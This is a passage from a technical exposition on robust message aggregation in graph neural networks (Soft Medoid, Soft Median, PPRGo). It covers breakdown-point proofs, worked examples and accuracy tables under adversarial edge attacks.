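The geometric median can be any point in space, whereas the medoid must be one of the inputs. Both rotate and shift with the data, and both have a breakdown point of one half for large samples.

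In the running example, the message 0.9 has a total distance of 10.5 to the seven messages. The totals for the other genuine messages are between 10.6 and 11.4, and the total for each −4 is 25. The medoid is therefore 0.9, and so is the geometric median, which in one dimension is the ordinary median.

The geometric median also comes with an explicit bound on its shift. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) derives the bound for optimisation with some corrupted inputs. If at most $B<n/2$ of $n$ inputs are bad, the geometric median lies no further from the mean of the genuine inputs than

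$$2\left(1+\frac{B}{n-2B}\right)$$

times their average distance from that mean. The five genuine messages in the example lie 0.12 from their mean on average, and with $n=7$ and $B=2$ the factor is 10/3. The estimate therefore stays within 0.4 of 1.0 wherever the attacker puts the two false messages, and the node keeps its class.

The geometric median is difficult to compute. *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025) notes that in two or more dimensions it has no general closed-form solution in radicals, and that the distances in its objective are not differentiable everywhere. The standard approximation is Weiszfeld's algorithm from 1937, which *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013) writes as repeated averaging. The algorithm weights each input by $1/\lVert x_j-z\rVert$, where $z$ is the current guess, normalises the weights,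 takes the weighted mean as the next guess and repeats. If a guess lands on an input, the algorithm divides by zero, so it does not converge from every starting point. *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (2016) gives a method whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the data, but it is still iterative. A graph network would have to run such a loop inside every aggregation and, in training, compute gradients through it.

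The medoid can be computed from the pairwise distances between inputs, without a loop. But it keeps only one message, and only that message receives a gradient. On the unattacked Cora ML graph, Geisler and colleagues measured an accuracy of 72.4% for a network with medoid aggregation and 83.5% for the same network with ordinary aggregation.

### From one input to a weighted average

The Soft Medoid gives every input a weight that falls with its total distance to the others:

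$$t_{\text{SM}}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^n \hat s_i x_i,\qquad \hat s_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{j}\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\right)}{\sum_{q}\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{j}\lVert x_j-x_q\rVert\right)}$$

The weights come from a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on central inputs. All the weight moves to the medoid as $T$ approaches 0, while the weights become equal and give the plain mean as $T$ grows towards infinity. Between these limits, every weight changes smoothly with the inputs, so every neighbour receives some gradient.

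At $T=1$ in the running example, each −4 gets about half a millionth of the weight of 0.9, because their total distances differ by 14.5 and $e^{-14.5}\approx 5\times10^{-7}$. The estimate is 0.97, which is closer to the clean mean of 1.0 than the median's 0.9 is, because the Soft Medoid still averages the genuine messages. Two false messages at −0.5 lower the estimate slightly more, to 0.95, because they lie nearer to the rest and each keeps a weight of about 0.5%.

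The table gives the estimate at other temperatures when both false messages have the value shown:

| Temperature | Two at −0.5 | Two at −4 | Two at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (medoid) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.90 |
| infinite (mean) | 0.57 | −0.43 | −27.86 |

The Soft Medoid's weights are positive and sum to 1, so it always lies inside the convex hull of its inputs. The coordinate-wise median can fall outside the hull, as it did for the points (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). These points are equally far apart, so the Soft Medoid weights them equally at any positive temperature and returns their mean, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

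### Why the breakdown point is one half at every finite temperature

The Soft Medoid is a weighted average with only positive weights, but it has the same breakdown point as the median because its weights shrink exponentially with distance, much faster than an outlier's value grows. An expectile's weights are also all positive, but they don't shrink this way, so a single input can break it.

Geisler and colleagues illustrate the proof with a simple case. Suppose $g$ genuine inputs all lie at the origin and $m$ false ones all lie at a single point at distance $p$. A false input has a total distance of $gp$, since it is $p$ away from each genuine input and 0 away from the other false ones. A genuine input has a total distance of $mp$. The ratio of their weights is then

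$$\frac{\hat s_{\text{false}}}{\hat s_{\text{genuine}}}=\exp\left(-\frac{(g-m)\,p}{T}\right)$$

When genuine inputs are the majority, $g-m$ is positive and the ratio falls exponentially as $p$ grows. The estimate's distance from the origin, $m\,\hat s_{\text{false}}\,p$, then tends to zero because $\hat s_{\text{false}}$ shrinks exponentially in $p$. With $g=m$, the ratio is always 1 and the estimate is $p/2$, so the attacker can move it as far as they like. At infinite temperature, the ratio is 1 for any $g$ and $m$, so the guarantee requires $T$ to be finite.

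Real inputs are spread out, and an attacker need not put all the false ones in one place. The triangle inequality covers this general case. Let all genuine inputs lie within a radius $R$ of the origin, and consider a false input at distance $r$. Its total distance exceeds that of any genuine input by at least

$$(g-m)\,r-R\,(3g+m)$$

The distances among the false inputs cancel in this comparison, so it does not matter how those inputs are arranged. The false input's contribution to the estimate is at most $r$ times the exponential of minus this quantity divided by $T$. This bound has a finite maximum whenever $g>m$, so the finite-sample breakdown point is $\lfloor(n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, the highest possible.

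Geisler and colleagues' full proof uses a more general result about approximations to the medoid and the geometric median. They replace a minority of inputs with a cluster at distance $p$ and let $p$ grow. An approximation keeps the optimal breakdown point if its shift divided by $p$ tends to zero, even if it is otherwise inaccurate.

The simple case also indicates how large the shift can get. The expression $p\,e^{-(g-m)p/T}$ is largest at $p=T/(g-m)$, so the estimate can never move further than

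$$\frac{m}{g}\cdot\frac{T}{e\,(g-m)}$$

This limit is proportional to the temperature. With five genuine and two false inputs, it is 0.05 at $T=1$ and 2.45 at $T=50$. The larger value is enough to change the class in the running example, and at $T=50$ two messages at −4 do change it. Moving them to −18 lowers the estimate to about −1.19, close to the worst case, but at −100 they have almost no effect. For messages that are not all equal, Geisler and colleagues prove that the maximum bias is finite below the breakdown point, but they leave a formula for it to others.

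They measured the bias in a simulation with 50 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, replacing some with outliers at a single location. With outliers at distance 1,000, high temperatures gave a lower bias than the medoid, because the estimator ignored the outliers and averaged everything else. At distance 10, high temperatures gave a higher bias once outliers made up a large share of the points. The difference arises because, with 20 outliers among the 50 points and $T=100$, an outlier at distance 10 keeps about $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of a genuine point's weight, while one at distance 1,000 keeps about $e^{-100}$.

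### The weighted version inside a graph network

A GCN weights its messages, so the Soft Medoid needs a weighted form before it can replace the usual sum. Let $a_i$ be the weight of input $i$ in the normalised adjacency matrix. Then

$$t_{\text{WSM}}(X,a)=c\sum_i s_i a_i x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j a_j\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\right)}{\sum_q\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j a_j\lVert x_j-x_q\rVert\right)}$$

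The factor $c=\sum_j a_j/\sum_j s_j a_j$ restores the total weight that the messages had before. The weights $a_j$ appear both inside the exponential, where they make distances to important neighbours count for more, and outside it, where they make the average a weighted one. As $T$ grows, the formula becomes $\sum_i a_i x_i$, the ordinary GCN aggregation. The messages have already been multiplied by $W$, so the distances are between learned representations rather than raw word vectors.

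The weighted estimate stays bounded as long as the false messages have less total weight than the genuine ones, regardless of how many there are of each. An attacker can exploit this, because a GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few edges. Suppose again that $v$ has four neighbours with four neighbours each, and that the attacker connects it to four nodes that previously had a single edge. The four false messages have a total weight of 0.77, and the five genuine ones, including the node's own, have 0.71. Four insertions are therefore enough to break the estimate, whereas the unweighted version and the median require five. False neighbours with many edges get less weight, so the attacker needs more of them.

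The weights also change the meaning of $T$. If seven messages have weights of 1/7 each, the sum inside the exponential is an average distance instead of a total, and $T=1$ has the effect of $T=7$ in the unweighted formula. The running example with two messages at −4 then gives 0.75 instead of 0.97. Geisler and colleagues mostly used temperatures between 0.2 and 1 in their experiments. Those values apply to the weighted form and to messages whose scale the network learns, so they do not correspond directly to rows of the table above.

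Computing all pairwise distances takes time and memory proportional to the square of the number of inputs. A node with 246 neighbours requires 247², or about 61,000, distances. Geisler and colleagues therefore apply the estimator only to the $k$ neighbours with the largest weights. With $k=64$, no node needs more than 4,096 distances, and the time and memory needed for the whole graph grow in proportion to the number of nodes. This limit helps with a few very well-connected nodes, but most nodes in a citation graph have too few neighbours.

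### Graph diffusion and nodes with few neighbours

A majority of genuine inputs gives little protection when a node has only two or three inputs. Geisler and colleagues sorted nodes by degree into eight bins of roughly equal size, and only the top bin contained nodes with more than 12 neighbours. They suspected that an estimator with so few data points can hardly tell outliers from ordinary variation. Their main model therefore uses graph diffusion to enlarge every neighbourhood before aggregating.

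Klicpera, Weißenberger and Günnemann (2019), in *Diffusion Improves Graph Learning*, introduced this preprocessing step, which they call graph diffusion convolution (GDC). The version with personalised PageRank follows a random walk from node $v$. Before each step the walk ends with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise it moves to a random neighbour of its current node. The probability of ending at node $u$ becomes the strength of the link between $v$ and $u$. In matrix form,

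$$S=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\alpha(1-\alpha)^i P^i=\alpha\big(I-(1-\alpha)P\big)^{-1}$$

where $P=AD^{-1}$ holds the probabilities of a single step, $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, and column $v$ of $S$ describes the walk from $v$. Nearly all entries of $S$ are positive, so GDC keeps only the $k$ largest in each column, or those above a threshold, and rescales the result. The network then uses these weighted links instead of the original edges. Fast approximations avoid computing the full matrix.

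Geisler and colleagues set $\alpha=0.15$, with $k=64$ on Cora ML and Citeseer and $k=32$ on PubMed. At this value of $\alpha$, 15% of walks end where they started and 13% after one step, so 72% of the weight comes from walks of at least two steps. A node with four neighbours can receive dozens of messages. Diffusion helps only if nearby nodes tend to share a class, which Klicpera and colleagues state as a limitation. This assumption holds reasonably well on citation graphs. On the unattacked Cora ML graph, diffusion raised a GCN's accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5%.

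Diffusion probably helps against an attacker by providing a larger sample in which the genuine messages form a recognisable cluster. On a rough estimate, it leaves the attacker's share of the weight almost unchanged, because a false edge now brings in the false neighbour's surroundings as well. Suppose a node has four genuine edges and two false ones. Without diffusion, the two false messages make up 29% of seven inputs. With diffusion, a third of the walks that leave the node start along a false edge, and about 28% of the weight goes to nodes reached through false edges, ignoring walks that return.

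The experiments support combining diffusion with the Soft Medoid more clearly than using either alone. In tests with certificates, which guarantee that predictions hold under small changes, diffusion alone made a GCN barely more robust, while diffusion with the Soft Medoid made it much more robust, especially at nodes with few neighbours. A Soft Medoid without diffusion did no better than a plain GCN. However, Geisler and colleagues ran that model at $T=50$, where the estimator is close to a mean, so the comparison does not separate the effect of removing diffusion from that of raising the temperature.

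### Accuracy under transfer attacks

Geisler and colleagues tested the models against actual attacks on Cora ML by transferring three global evasion attacks from an undefended GCN to each trained model. The attacks were DICE, which randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them; a greedy attack that repeatedly flips the edge with the largest effect on the loss; and PGD. They could change up to about a fifth of all edges, and the Soft Medoid with diffusion was the most accurate model once the attacks were strong.

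Their 2021 follow-up gives exact figures for a budget of 10%. It also adds PR-BCD, a variant of PGD that saves memory by considering a random block of node pairs at a time. Geisler and colleagues again computed the attacks on a plain GCN. The accuracies on Cora ML, in percent, were:

| Model | No attack | Greedy | PGD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 | 64.5 |
| GCN with diffusion | 84.2 | 67.2 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
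| RobustGCN | 81.9 | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.4 |
| Jaccard | 81.8 | 66.1 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| SVD | 78.1 | 75.1 | 71.9 | 72.4 |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion | 81.9 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 76.1 |

PR-BCD lowered the GCN's accuracy by 18.2 points and the Soft Medoid's by 5.8. Diffusion alone explains little of this difference, since the GCN with diffusion lost 16.8 points. SVD replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which removes many irregular edges. It lost only 5.7 points, slightly less than the Soft Medoid, but it was the least accurate model before the attack. Jaccard and RobustGCN were barely better than no defense.

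These results are good, but the attacker did not know about the defense. A NeurIPS reviewer of Geisler and colleagues made this objection in 2020 and asked for an attack that exploits the estimator's larger bias for small perturbations. In the running example, with $T=1$ in the unweighted formula, such an attack would place two false messages around 0.55, just outside the genuine ones, where they do the most damage and lower the estimate to 0.89. An attack computed on a GCN favours messages as far out as possible, which the Soft Medoid discounts most heavily.

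### Accuracy, training time and feature attacks

Lowering the temperature makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean graphs. On Cora ML, the Soft Medoid with diffusion reached an accuracy of 0.823 at $T=1$, 0.795 at $T=0.5$ and 0.770 at $T=0.2$. Its accuracy at $T=1$ equals that of a plain GCN and is 1.2 points below that of the GCN with diffusion. On Citeseer, accuracy fell much less, from 0.711 at $T=1$ to 0.702 at $T=0.2$, while the GCN reached 0.710. Geisler and colleagues found that certified robustness peaked near $T=0.2$ and declined at still lower temperatures, presumably because the estimator then depends on only one input. They recommend values between 0.2 and 1, depending on how much accuracy the user is willing to give up.

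Training is also slower. The average times per training epoch, in milliseconds on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, were:

| Model | Cora ML | Cora ML with diffusion | PubMed | PubMed with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 5.1 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 66.1 |
| RobustGCN | 8.7 | 7.5 | 135.5 | 136.6 |
| Jaccard | 19.1 | 147.8 | 84.9 | 585.4 |
| SVD | 119.4 | 120.8 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Soft Medoid | 41.2 | 210.9 | 86.0 | 497.8 |

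With diffusion, the Soft Medoid took about 30 times as long as the GCN on Cora ML and 7.5 times as long on PubMed. Geisler and colleagues describe its computational demands as comparable to those of SVD and Jaccard, which is fair. Even the maximum of 3,000 epochs would take less than 11 minutes on Cora ML. Diffusion increases the estimator's computation because it multiplies the number of inputs. A typical node on Cora ML has about five inputs and therefore 25 pairwise distances, compared with up to 4,096 after diffusion. The memory needed for these distances became a problem on larger graphs, and the same group later replaced the Soft Medoid with a less computationally demanding estimator.

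Geisler and colleagues found that the Soft Medoid was more robust than a GCN to false edges but less robust to changes in node features, though they also give a configuration that does better against feature attacks. The weaker robustness to feature changes is likely because a mean dilutes a small change to one input, whereas an estimator that concentrates on central inputs may not. If an attacker shifts the middle of five genuine messages by 0.05, the mean moves by 0.01, but the medoid moves by the full 0.05 because the shifted message is still the most central.

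## The Soft Median, a cheaper version for large graphs

The Soft Medoid compares every message a node receives with every other, so a node that receives 64 messages requires computing 4,096 distances. In 2021, Geisler and colleagues replaced it with the Soft Median, which compares each message only with the coordinate-wise median of all the messages. This reduces the number of distances to 64 and keeps the breakdown point at one half.

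### Distance to the coordinate-wise median

Let $\bar x$ be the coordinate-wise median of $n$ messages with $d$ coordinates each. The Soft Median is a weighted average of the messages:

$$t_{\text{SMed}}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^n s_i x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert/(T\sqrt d)\right)}{\sum_q\exp\left(-\lVert x_q-\bar x\rVert/(T\sqrt d)\right)}$$

As $T$ approaches 0, all the weight moves to the message closest to $\bar x$, and as $T$ approaches infinity, the result becomes the plain mean. Euclidean distances tend to grow with the number of coordinates. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ offsets this, so a given temperature has a similar effect in narrow and wide layers.

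In the running example with two false messages at −4, the median is 0.9, and each −4 lies 4.9 from it. At $T=1$ its weight before normalisation is $e^{-4.9}\approx0.007$, compared with between 0.74 and 1 for the genuine messages, and the estimate is 0.97. If the false messages are at −0.5 instead, their distance is only 1.4 and their weight 0.25 each. The estimate falls to 0.84, so the nearer outliers do more harm. Other temperatures give:

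| Temperature | Two at −0.5 | Two at −4 | Two at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| infinite (mean) | 0.57 | −0.43 | −27.86 |

At $T=1$, two false messages do the most damage at about −0.17, where they lower the estimate to 0.83, so no placement of two messages can flip the class. At $T=10$, two messages at −10 lower the estimate to −0.32 and flip the class.

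The simple case from the Soft Medoid's proof shows how the two estimators differ. With $g$ genuine messages at the origin and $m<g$ false ones at distance $p$, the median stays at the origin, and each false message has $e^{-p/T}$ times the weight of a genuine one (in one dimension). The shift can then never exceed

$$\frac mg\cdot\frac Te$$

The Soft Medoid's limit has an extra factor of $g-m$ in the denominator, so it tightens as the genuine majority grows. The Soft Median doesn't discount an outlier more steeply when that majority is larger, because each weight depends on one distance rather than a sum over all the messages. With five genuine and two false messages at $T=1$, the limit is 0.15 for the Soft Median and 0.05 for the unweighted Soft Medoid.

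Like the Soft Medoid, the Soft Median always stays inside the convex hull of its inputs, but its result depends on the choice of axes. It weights the points (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) equally, because all three are equally far from their coordinate-wise median. If one rotates these points so that the direction (1,1,1) becomes the third axis and one of the points lies in the plane of the second and third axes, the median is no longer equally far from all of them. At $T=1$ the weights become 27%, 36% and 36%, whereas the Soft Medoid would keep them equal.

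### The measured shift is about 20% smaller

The running example suggests very large gains over a mean. Two messages at −4 shift the mean by 1.43 and the Soft Median by 0.03. Geisler and colleagues measured a much smaller gain in an actual network. They ran a PGD attack with budgets of up to 25% of the edges and compared the nodes' vectors after the first aggregation with those on the clean graph. At $T=0.2$ and with graph diffusion, the Soft Median's vectors moved about 20% less than those of a GCN's weighted sum. (They do not specify the source of this attack, but they transferred their other global attacks from a plain GCN unless they called them direct.)

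The example also offers a likely explanation for the measured figure. Few existing nodes will have messages as extreme as −4, so most false messages probably lie fairly close to the genuine ones, where the Soft Median barely discounts them. Two false messages at about 0.4, for instance, would shift the mean by 0.17 and the Soft Median, at $T=1$, by 0.14, roughly 20% less. The example is one-dimensional and uses a different temperature, so it can't establish this explanation.

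The Soft Medoid's vectors moved even less in the same test, but its accuracy under attack was no better overall. A change in the vectors affects accuracy only if it moves a node across a class boundary, so the average shift is a rough guide to robustness.

### The breakdown proof

The appendix of the 2021 paper proves that the Soft Median has the highest possible breakdown point, $\lfloor(n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, for every finite temperature. The proof is shorter than the Soft Medoid's because it relies mostly on the robustness of the coordinate-wise median.

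Suppose an attacker has replaced $m$ of the $n$ messages, with $m<n/2$. In each coordinate, the median stays within the range of the clean values, so $\bar x$ lies in the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the clean messages. Let $Q$ be the length of this box's diagonal and let $\tau=T\sqrt d$. Every clean message is within $Q$ of $\bar x$, so its weight before normalisation is at least $e^{-Q/\tau}$, and the denominator of the softmax is at least $(n-m)e^{-Q/\tau}$ whatever the attacker does.

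A false message at distance $r$ from $\bar x$ pulls the estimate away from $\bar x$ by at most $r\,e^{-r/\tau}$ divided by that denominator. The product $r\,e^{-r/\tau}$ tends to zero as $r$ grows and is never larger than $\tau/e$. Adding the genuine messages, which together contribute at most $Q$, gives

$$\lVert t_{\text{SMed}}-\bar x\rVert\le Q+\frac{m}{n-m}\cdot\frac{\tau}{e}\,e^{Q/\tau}$$

This is finite, and $\bar x$ stays inside the box, so the estimate remains bounded. The guarantee ends once false messages make up half of the inputs, which is the general limit for translation-equivariant estimators.

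Geisler and colleagues take limits instead of deriving this explicit bound. They mistakenly write that the false message's contribution vanishes as its distance from the median tends to zero, when the argument needs the distance to tend to infinity. The theorem still holds. The explicit bound is loose because it has to cover every possible clean sample, so it is not a realistic estimate of the damage.

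### Edge weights and cost

Inside a graph network, the Soft Median has to respect the edge weights $a_i$. The weighted version is

$$t_{\text{WSMed}}(X,a)=C\sum_i s_i a_i x_i,\qquad C=\frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_j s_j a_j}$$

where the distances in $s_i$ now run to the weighted coordinate-wise median, the value in each coordinate that splits the total edge weight in half. The factor $C$ restores the original total weight, as $c$ does in the weighted Soft Medoid.

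The proof extends to weighted messages by treating each weight as a number of copies. If two messages have weights 0.2 and 0.3, one can replace them with two and three identical copies and apply the unweighted estimator. Geisler and colleagues used the same method for the Soft Medoid in 2020. It works for any rational weights, and a computer stores only rational numbers. The guarantee therefore depends on the total weight of the false messages, as it does for the Soft Medoid.

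The two estimators use edge weights differently, however. In the Soft Medoid, the weights also scale the distances inside the exponential, which lowered the running example's estimate from 0.97 to 0.75 at $T=1$. The Soft Median's distances don't include the weights, and its estimate is 0.97 with or without them. Comparing the two methods at the same nominal temperature is therefore not very informative.

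With $k$ links per node after graph diffusion, the Soft Median's time and memory grow in proportion to $k$ instead of $k^2$ (for a fixed number of coordinates). On arXiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers, the Soft Medoid needs about 694 million pairwise distances per layer at $k=64$. At four bytes each, these take up 2.8 GB, compared with 43 MB for the Soft Median's distances to the median. Geisler and colleagues had to shrink the Soft Medoid network to fit it into memory on this graph, and its accuracy without any attack was 56.7%, compared with 66.6% for the Soft Median network and 70.6% for a GCN.

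The Soft Median still takes more computation than a sum because it has to compute medians and distances. It also doesn't reduce the memory that the rest of the network uses. Training an ordinary three-layer GCN on Products, a graph of 2.4 million products sold on Amazon, already took about 30 GB. Fitting the Soft Median with diffusion on a 32 GB card required a narrower network, and its clean accuracy was 65.6%, compared with 75.1% for the GCN.

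### PPRGo, a network with one aggregation

Stacked layers are the main obstacle on very large graphs. A node's prediction requires its neighbours' vectors, which require their neighbours' vectors, and so on. With 15 neighbours per node, three layers can involve more than 3,000 nodes for a single prediction. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks with Approximate PageRank* (Bojchevski, Gasteiger and colleagues, 2020) introduces PPRGo, a model that avoids this growth by aggregating only once.

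PPRGo first applies an ordinary neural network $f$ to each node's own features, which gives a vector of class scores $H_j=f(x_j)$. It then combines the scores of the $k$ nodes with the highest personalised PageRank as seen from node $i$:

$$z_i=\text{softmax}\left(\sum_{j\in N^k(i)}\pi(i)_j\,H_j\right)$$

Here $\pi(i)_j$ approximates the same random-walk probability that graph diffusion uses. Distant nodes can influence the prediction without any further layers.

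The model computes these probabilities before training. The algorithm keeps an estimate and a residual for each node it has reached, where the residual is probability it has yet to distribute. The whole residual starts at node $i$. At each step the algorithm picks a node with a large residual, adds that residual to the node's estimate, and divides a share $1-\alpha$ of it equally among the node's neighbours. It stops when every remaining residual is small compared with its node's degree. Most of the probability lies close to $i$, so the algorithm never visits most of the graph.

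Bojchevski and colleagues found that 32 nodes were usually enough. On a citation graph with over ten million papers, the top 32 held most of the PageRank weight on average, and using more hardly improved accuracy. Preprocessing, training and prediction together took under two minutes on one machine, while two other scalable methods had not finished after 24 hours.

To make PPRGo robust, Geisler and colleagues replaced its weighted sum with the weighted Soft Median. This combination suits the breakdown guarantee better than a stacked network does. Each $H_j$ depends only on node $j$'s own features, so an attacker who changes edges can change which messages arrive and how much weight each has, but not the messages themselves. There is also no second layer to compound errors from the first.

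The additional memory and time were negligible. On Papers100M, a citation graph with 111 million nodes and 1.6 billion edges, attacking the robust version of PPRGo took 2.85 GB of GPU memory and 14.7 seconds per step, compared with 2.81 GB and 14.8 seconds for the plain version. Storing a full matrix of all node pairs would take 49 million GB.

### How PR-BCD searches a large graph

Testing a defense at this size requires an attack that also fits in memory. PGD would take around 1 TB on arXiv. PR-BCD, short for projected randomized block coordinate descent, saves memory by storing flip probabilities only for a random block of node pairs. At each step it does the following:

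1. It raises or lowers the probabilities in the block along the gradient of the attack loss.
2. It projects them back onto the budget, as PGD does, which sets many of them to zero.
3. It keeps the pairs that still have a positive probability and replaces the others with new random pairs.

After a number of steps, the attack stops drawing new pairs and fine-tunes those it has, then samples the edges to flip. On the arXiv graph, a block of ten million pairs out of more than 14 billion needed 4.3 GB. The attack covers only a small part of the search space, but it was about as strong as PGD on the small graphs, where Geisler and colleagues could run both.

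The loss for the global attack is the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, where the margin is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. This function is steepest near zero and flattens at both ends, so the attack concentrates on nodes close to a class boundary.

### Transferred global attacks

Geisler and colleagues also ran the Soft Medoid's transfer test, with PR-BCD computed on a plain GCN and a budget of 10%, on the Soft Median and on larger graphs. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, in percent:

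| Model | Cora ML | PubMed | arXiv | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 / 64.5 | 78.1 / 62.0 | 70.6 / 23.5 | 75.1 / 46.5 |
| GCN with diffusion | 84.2 / 67.4 | 78.1 / 64.5 | 70.1 / 29.7 | 73.6 / 52.1 |
| PPRGo | 82.6 / 70.0 | 76.5 / 65.8 | 69.9 / 50.7 | 75.7 / 67.2 |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion | 81.9 / 76.1 | 77.4 / 71.1 | 56.7 / 46.0 | too large |
| Soft Median with diffusion | 82.4 / 75.2 | 76.9 / 70.8 | 66.6 / 42.0 | 65.6 / 58.0 |
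| Soft Median with PPRGo | 82.1 / 77.0 | 77.6 / 69.2 | 68.4 / 56.7 | 74.9 / 69.5 |

(The results for the GCN are not transfers, strictly speaking, since it is the type of model on which they computed the attack.)

On the two small graphs, the Soft Median with diffusion was about as accurate under attack as the Soft Medoid, so reducing the computation seems to lose little accuracy. The Soft Median with PPRGo was the most accurate of all on Cora ML, at 77.0%.

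On the large graphs, PPRGo appears to matter more than the Soft Median. On Products, switching from a GCN to plain PPRGo raised accuracy under attack by 20.7 points, and adding the Soft Median raised it by another 2.3. On arXiv, the two gains were 27.2 and 6.0 points. Part of PPRGo's advantage may come from the attack being transferred from a GCN, because edges chosen to harm a three-layer GCN may not necessarily harm a model with a single PageRank-weighted sum.

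The fall to 23.5% on arXiv is also less severe than it looks, because the budget is based on all edges, but the attack only has to damage the test nodes, which are 29% of the graph. Geisler and colleagues estimate that this gives the attacker about four times the budget per target that it has on the small graphs.

These figures are upper bounds because the attack was not adapted to the defense. When the same researchers attacked the diffusion version directly on Cora ML, its accuracy fell about six points further. They could not repeat this on large graphs, because differentiating through the diffusion of a whole graph required inverting a matrix with a row for every node.

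### Direct attacks on single nodes

A local attack on PPRGo does not require the inversion. Changing one node's outgoing links in a directed graph changes only one row of the transition matrix, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives a closed form for a matrix's inverse after such a change. Geisler and colleagues could therefore compute gradients through the PageRank weights and the Soft Median together. The following results come from attacking each model directly, with full knowledge of it.

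They attacked 40 correctly classified nodes per run, in the usual mix of confident, borderline and random targets. The table gives the percentage of targets whose class PR-BCD changed, with budgets as a share of the target's degree:

| Graph | Budget | GCN | PPRGo | Soft Median with PPRGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 25% | 37.5 | 31.7 | 20.8 |
| Cora ML | 100% | 95.8 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| Products | 25% | 95.0 | 85.8 | 8.3 |
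| Products | 100% | 99.2 | 95.0 | 25.0 |
| Papers100M | 25% | not tested | 92.5 | 32.5 |
| Papers100M | 100% | not tested | 97.5 | 30.0 |

Against direct attacks on the large graphs, most of the gain in robustness comes from the estimator. Plain PPRGo resisted the transferred attack on Products well, but it was nearly as vulnerable as a GCN to the direct one. The Soft Median reduced the direct attack's success rate from 85.8% to 8.3% at the smaller budget. On Papers100M, the rate fell from about 90% to about 30%. The two tables are not quite comparable because local and global attacks are different tasks, but the direct results are much better evidence for robust aggregation.

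The main text's summary of the Products result needs correcting. It reports that the defense cut the success rate from 90% to 1% at a budget of 50%, but the appendix gives 92.5% and 14.2%. The appendix also lists 0.8% at that budget for DICE, the attack that picks edges at random, so the 1% may have come from the wrong attack. A fall to 14.2% is still a large improvement.

The Papers100M result comes from a single run on 40 nodes, so 32.5% is 13 nodes. PR-BCD also searched at most 75,000 of the 111 million nodes, or 0.07%, because it looked at blocks of 2,500 candidate neighbours for 30 steps. That was enough against plain PPRGo, where almost any distant node of the wrong class will do. Against the Soft Median, the attacker needs nodes at just the right distance, like the −0.17 in the example, and a small random sample may contain few of them. A longer search might well succeed more often.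 The success rate hardly changed between budgets of 25% and 100%, which would fit a search that found few useful additional edges, though the targets also differed between budgets.

On Cora ML, the same attack could consider every node as a neighbour, and it changed the class of 41.7% of the targets at a budget of 100% of each target's degree. Nettack, used here as a transfer attack, changed 31.7% on the same model. At this budget, false edges can make up at most half of a target's edges. Some of the PageRank weight always stays at the target itself, so by a rough estimate the false edges carry slightly less than half of the total weight. Most of these nodes therefore probably changed class without the Soft Median breaking down.

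## What a high breakdown point does and does not prove

On Cora ML, a direct attack with a budget equal to each target's degree changed the class of 41.7% of targets, although the Soft Median has the highest possible breakdown point and had probably not broken down at most of them. The theory and this result are compatible, because the case for robust aggregation depends on more than the theorem. Written out, it has four premises:

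1. Attacks work by adding outliers to the messages that a node receives.
2. The outliers remain a minority of those messages.
3. As long as they do, the aggregate's shift is finite.
4. A finite shift leaves the node's class unchanged.

The breakdown proofs for the median, the Soft Medoid and the Soft Median establish only the third premise. The other premises are claims about graphs and attackers, and the fourth is false as stated.

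### How small a shift has to be

In the last layer of a GCN, the aggregated vector holds the class scores. Let $\gamma$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A shift of length $b$ can reduce the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt2\,b$, so the class is safe if

$$\sqrt2\,b<\gamma$$

The breakdown theorem guarantees only that $b<\infty$. To guarantee that the predicted class doesn't change, one must find a numerical bound on $b$ and compare it with the margin.

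The explicit bound for the Soft Median gives such a number. In the running example, the median of the seven messages stays between 0.8 and 1.2 wherever the attacker puts the two false ones. At $T=1$, the estimate is guaranteed to be within 0.62 of the median, so it is at least 0.18 and the class is provably safe. At $T=10$, the bound grows to 1.93, which is too large to guarantee the class. The bound also becomes weaker with more coordinates. If 64 coordinates all had the same spread as the example, the bound at $T=1$ would be eight times as large, about 5, while a class that depended on one of these coordinates would still have a margin of about 1.

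In their 2020 paper, Geisler and colleagues say that deriving the Soft Medoid's maximum bias is out of scope. Their appendix does give a worst-case bound of $n+1$ times the largest distance between a clean input and the clean estimate, but they call it rather loose. With two of the example's five messages replaced, the bound is $6\times0.2=1.2$, and a shift that large would be enough to flip the class. The true maximum for the median is 0.2.

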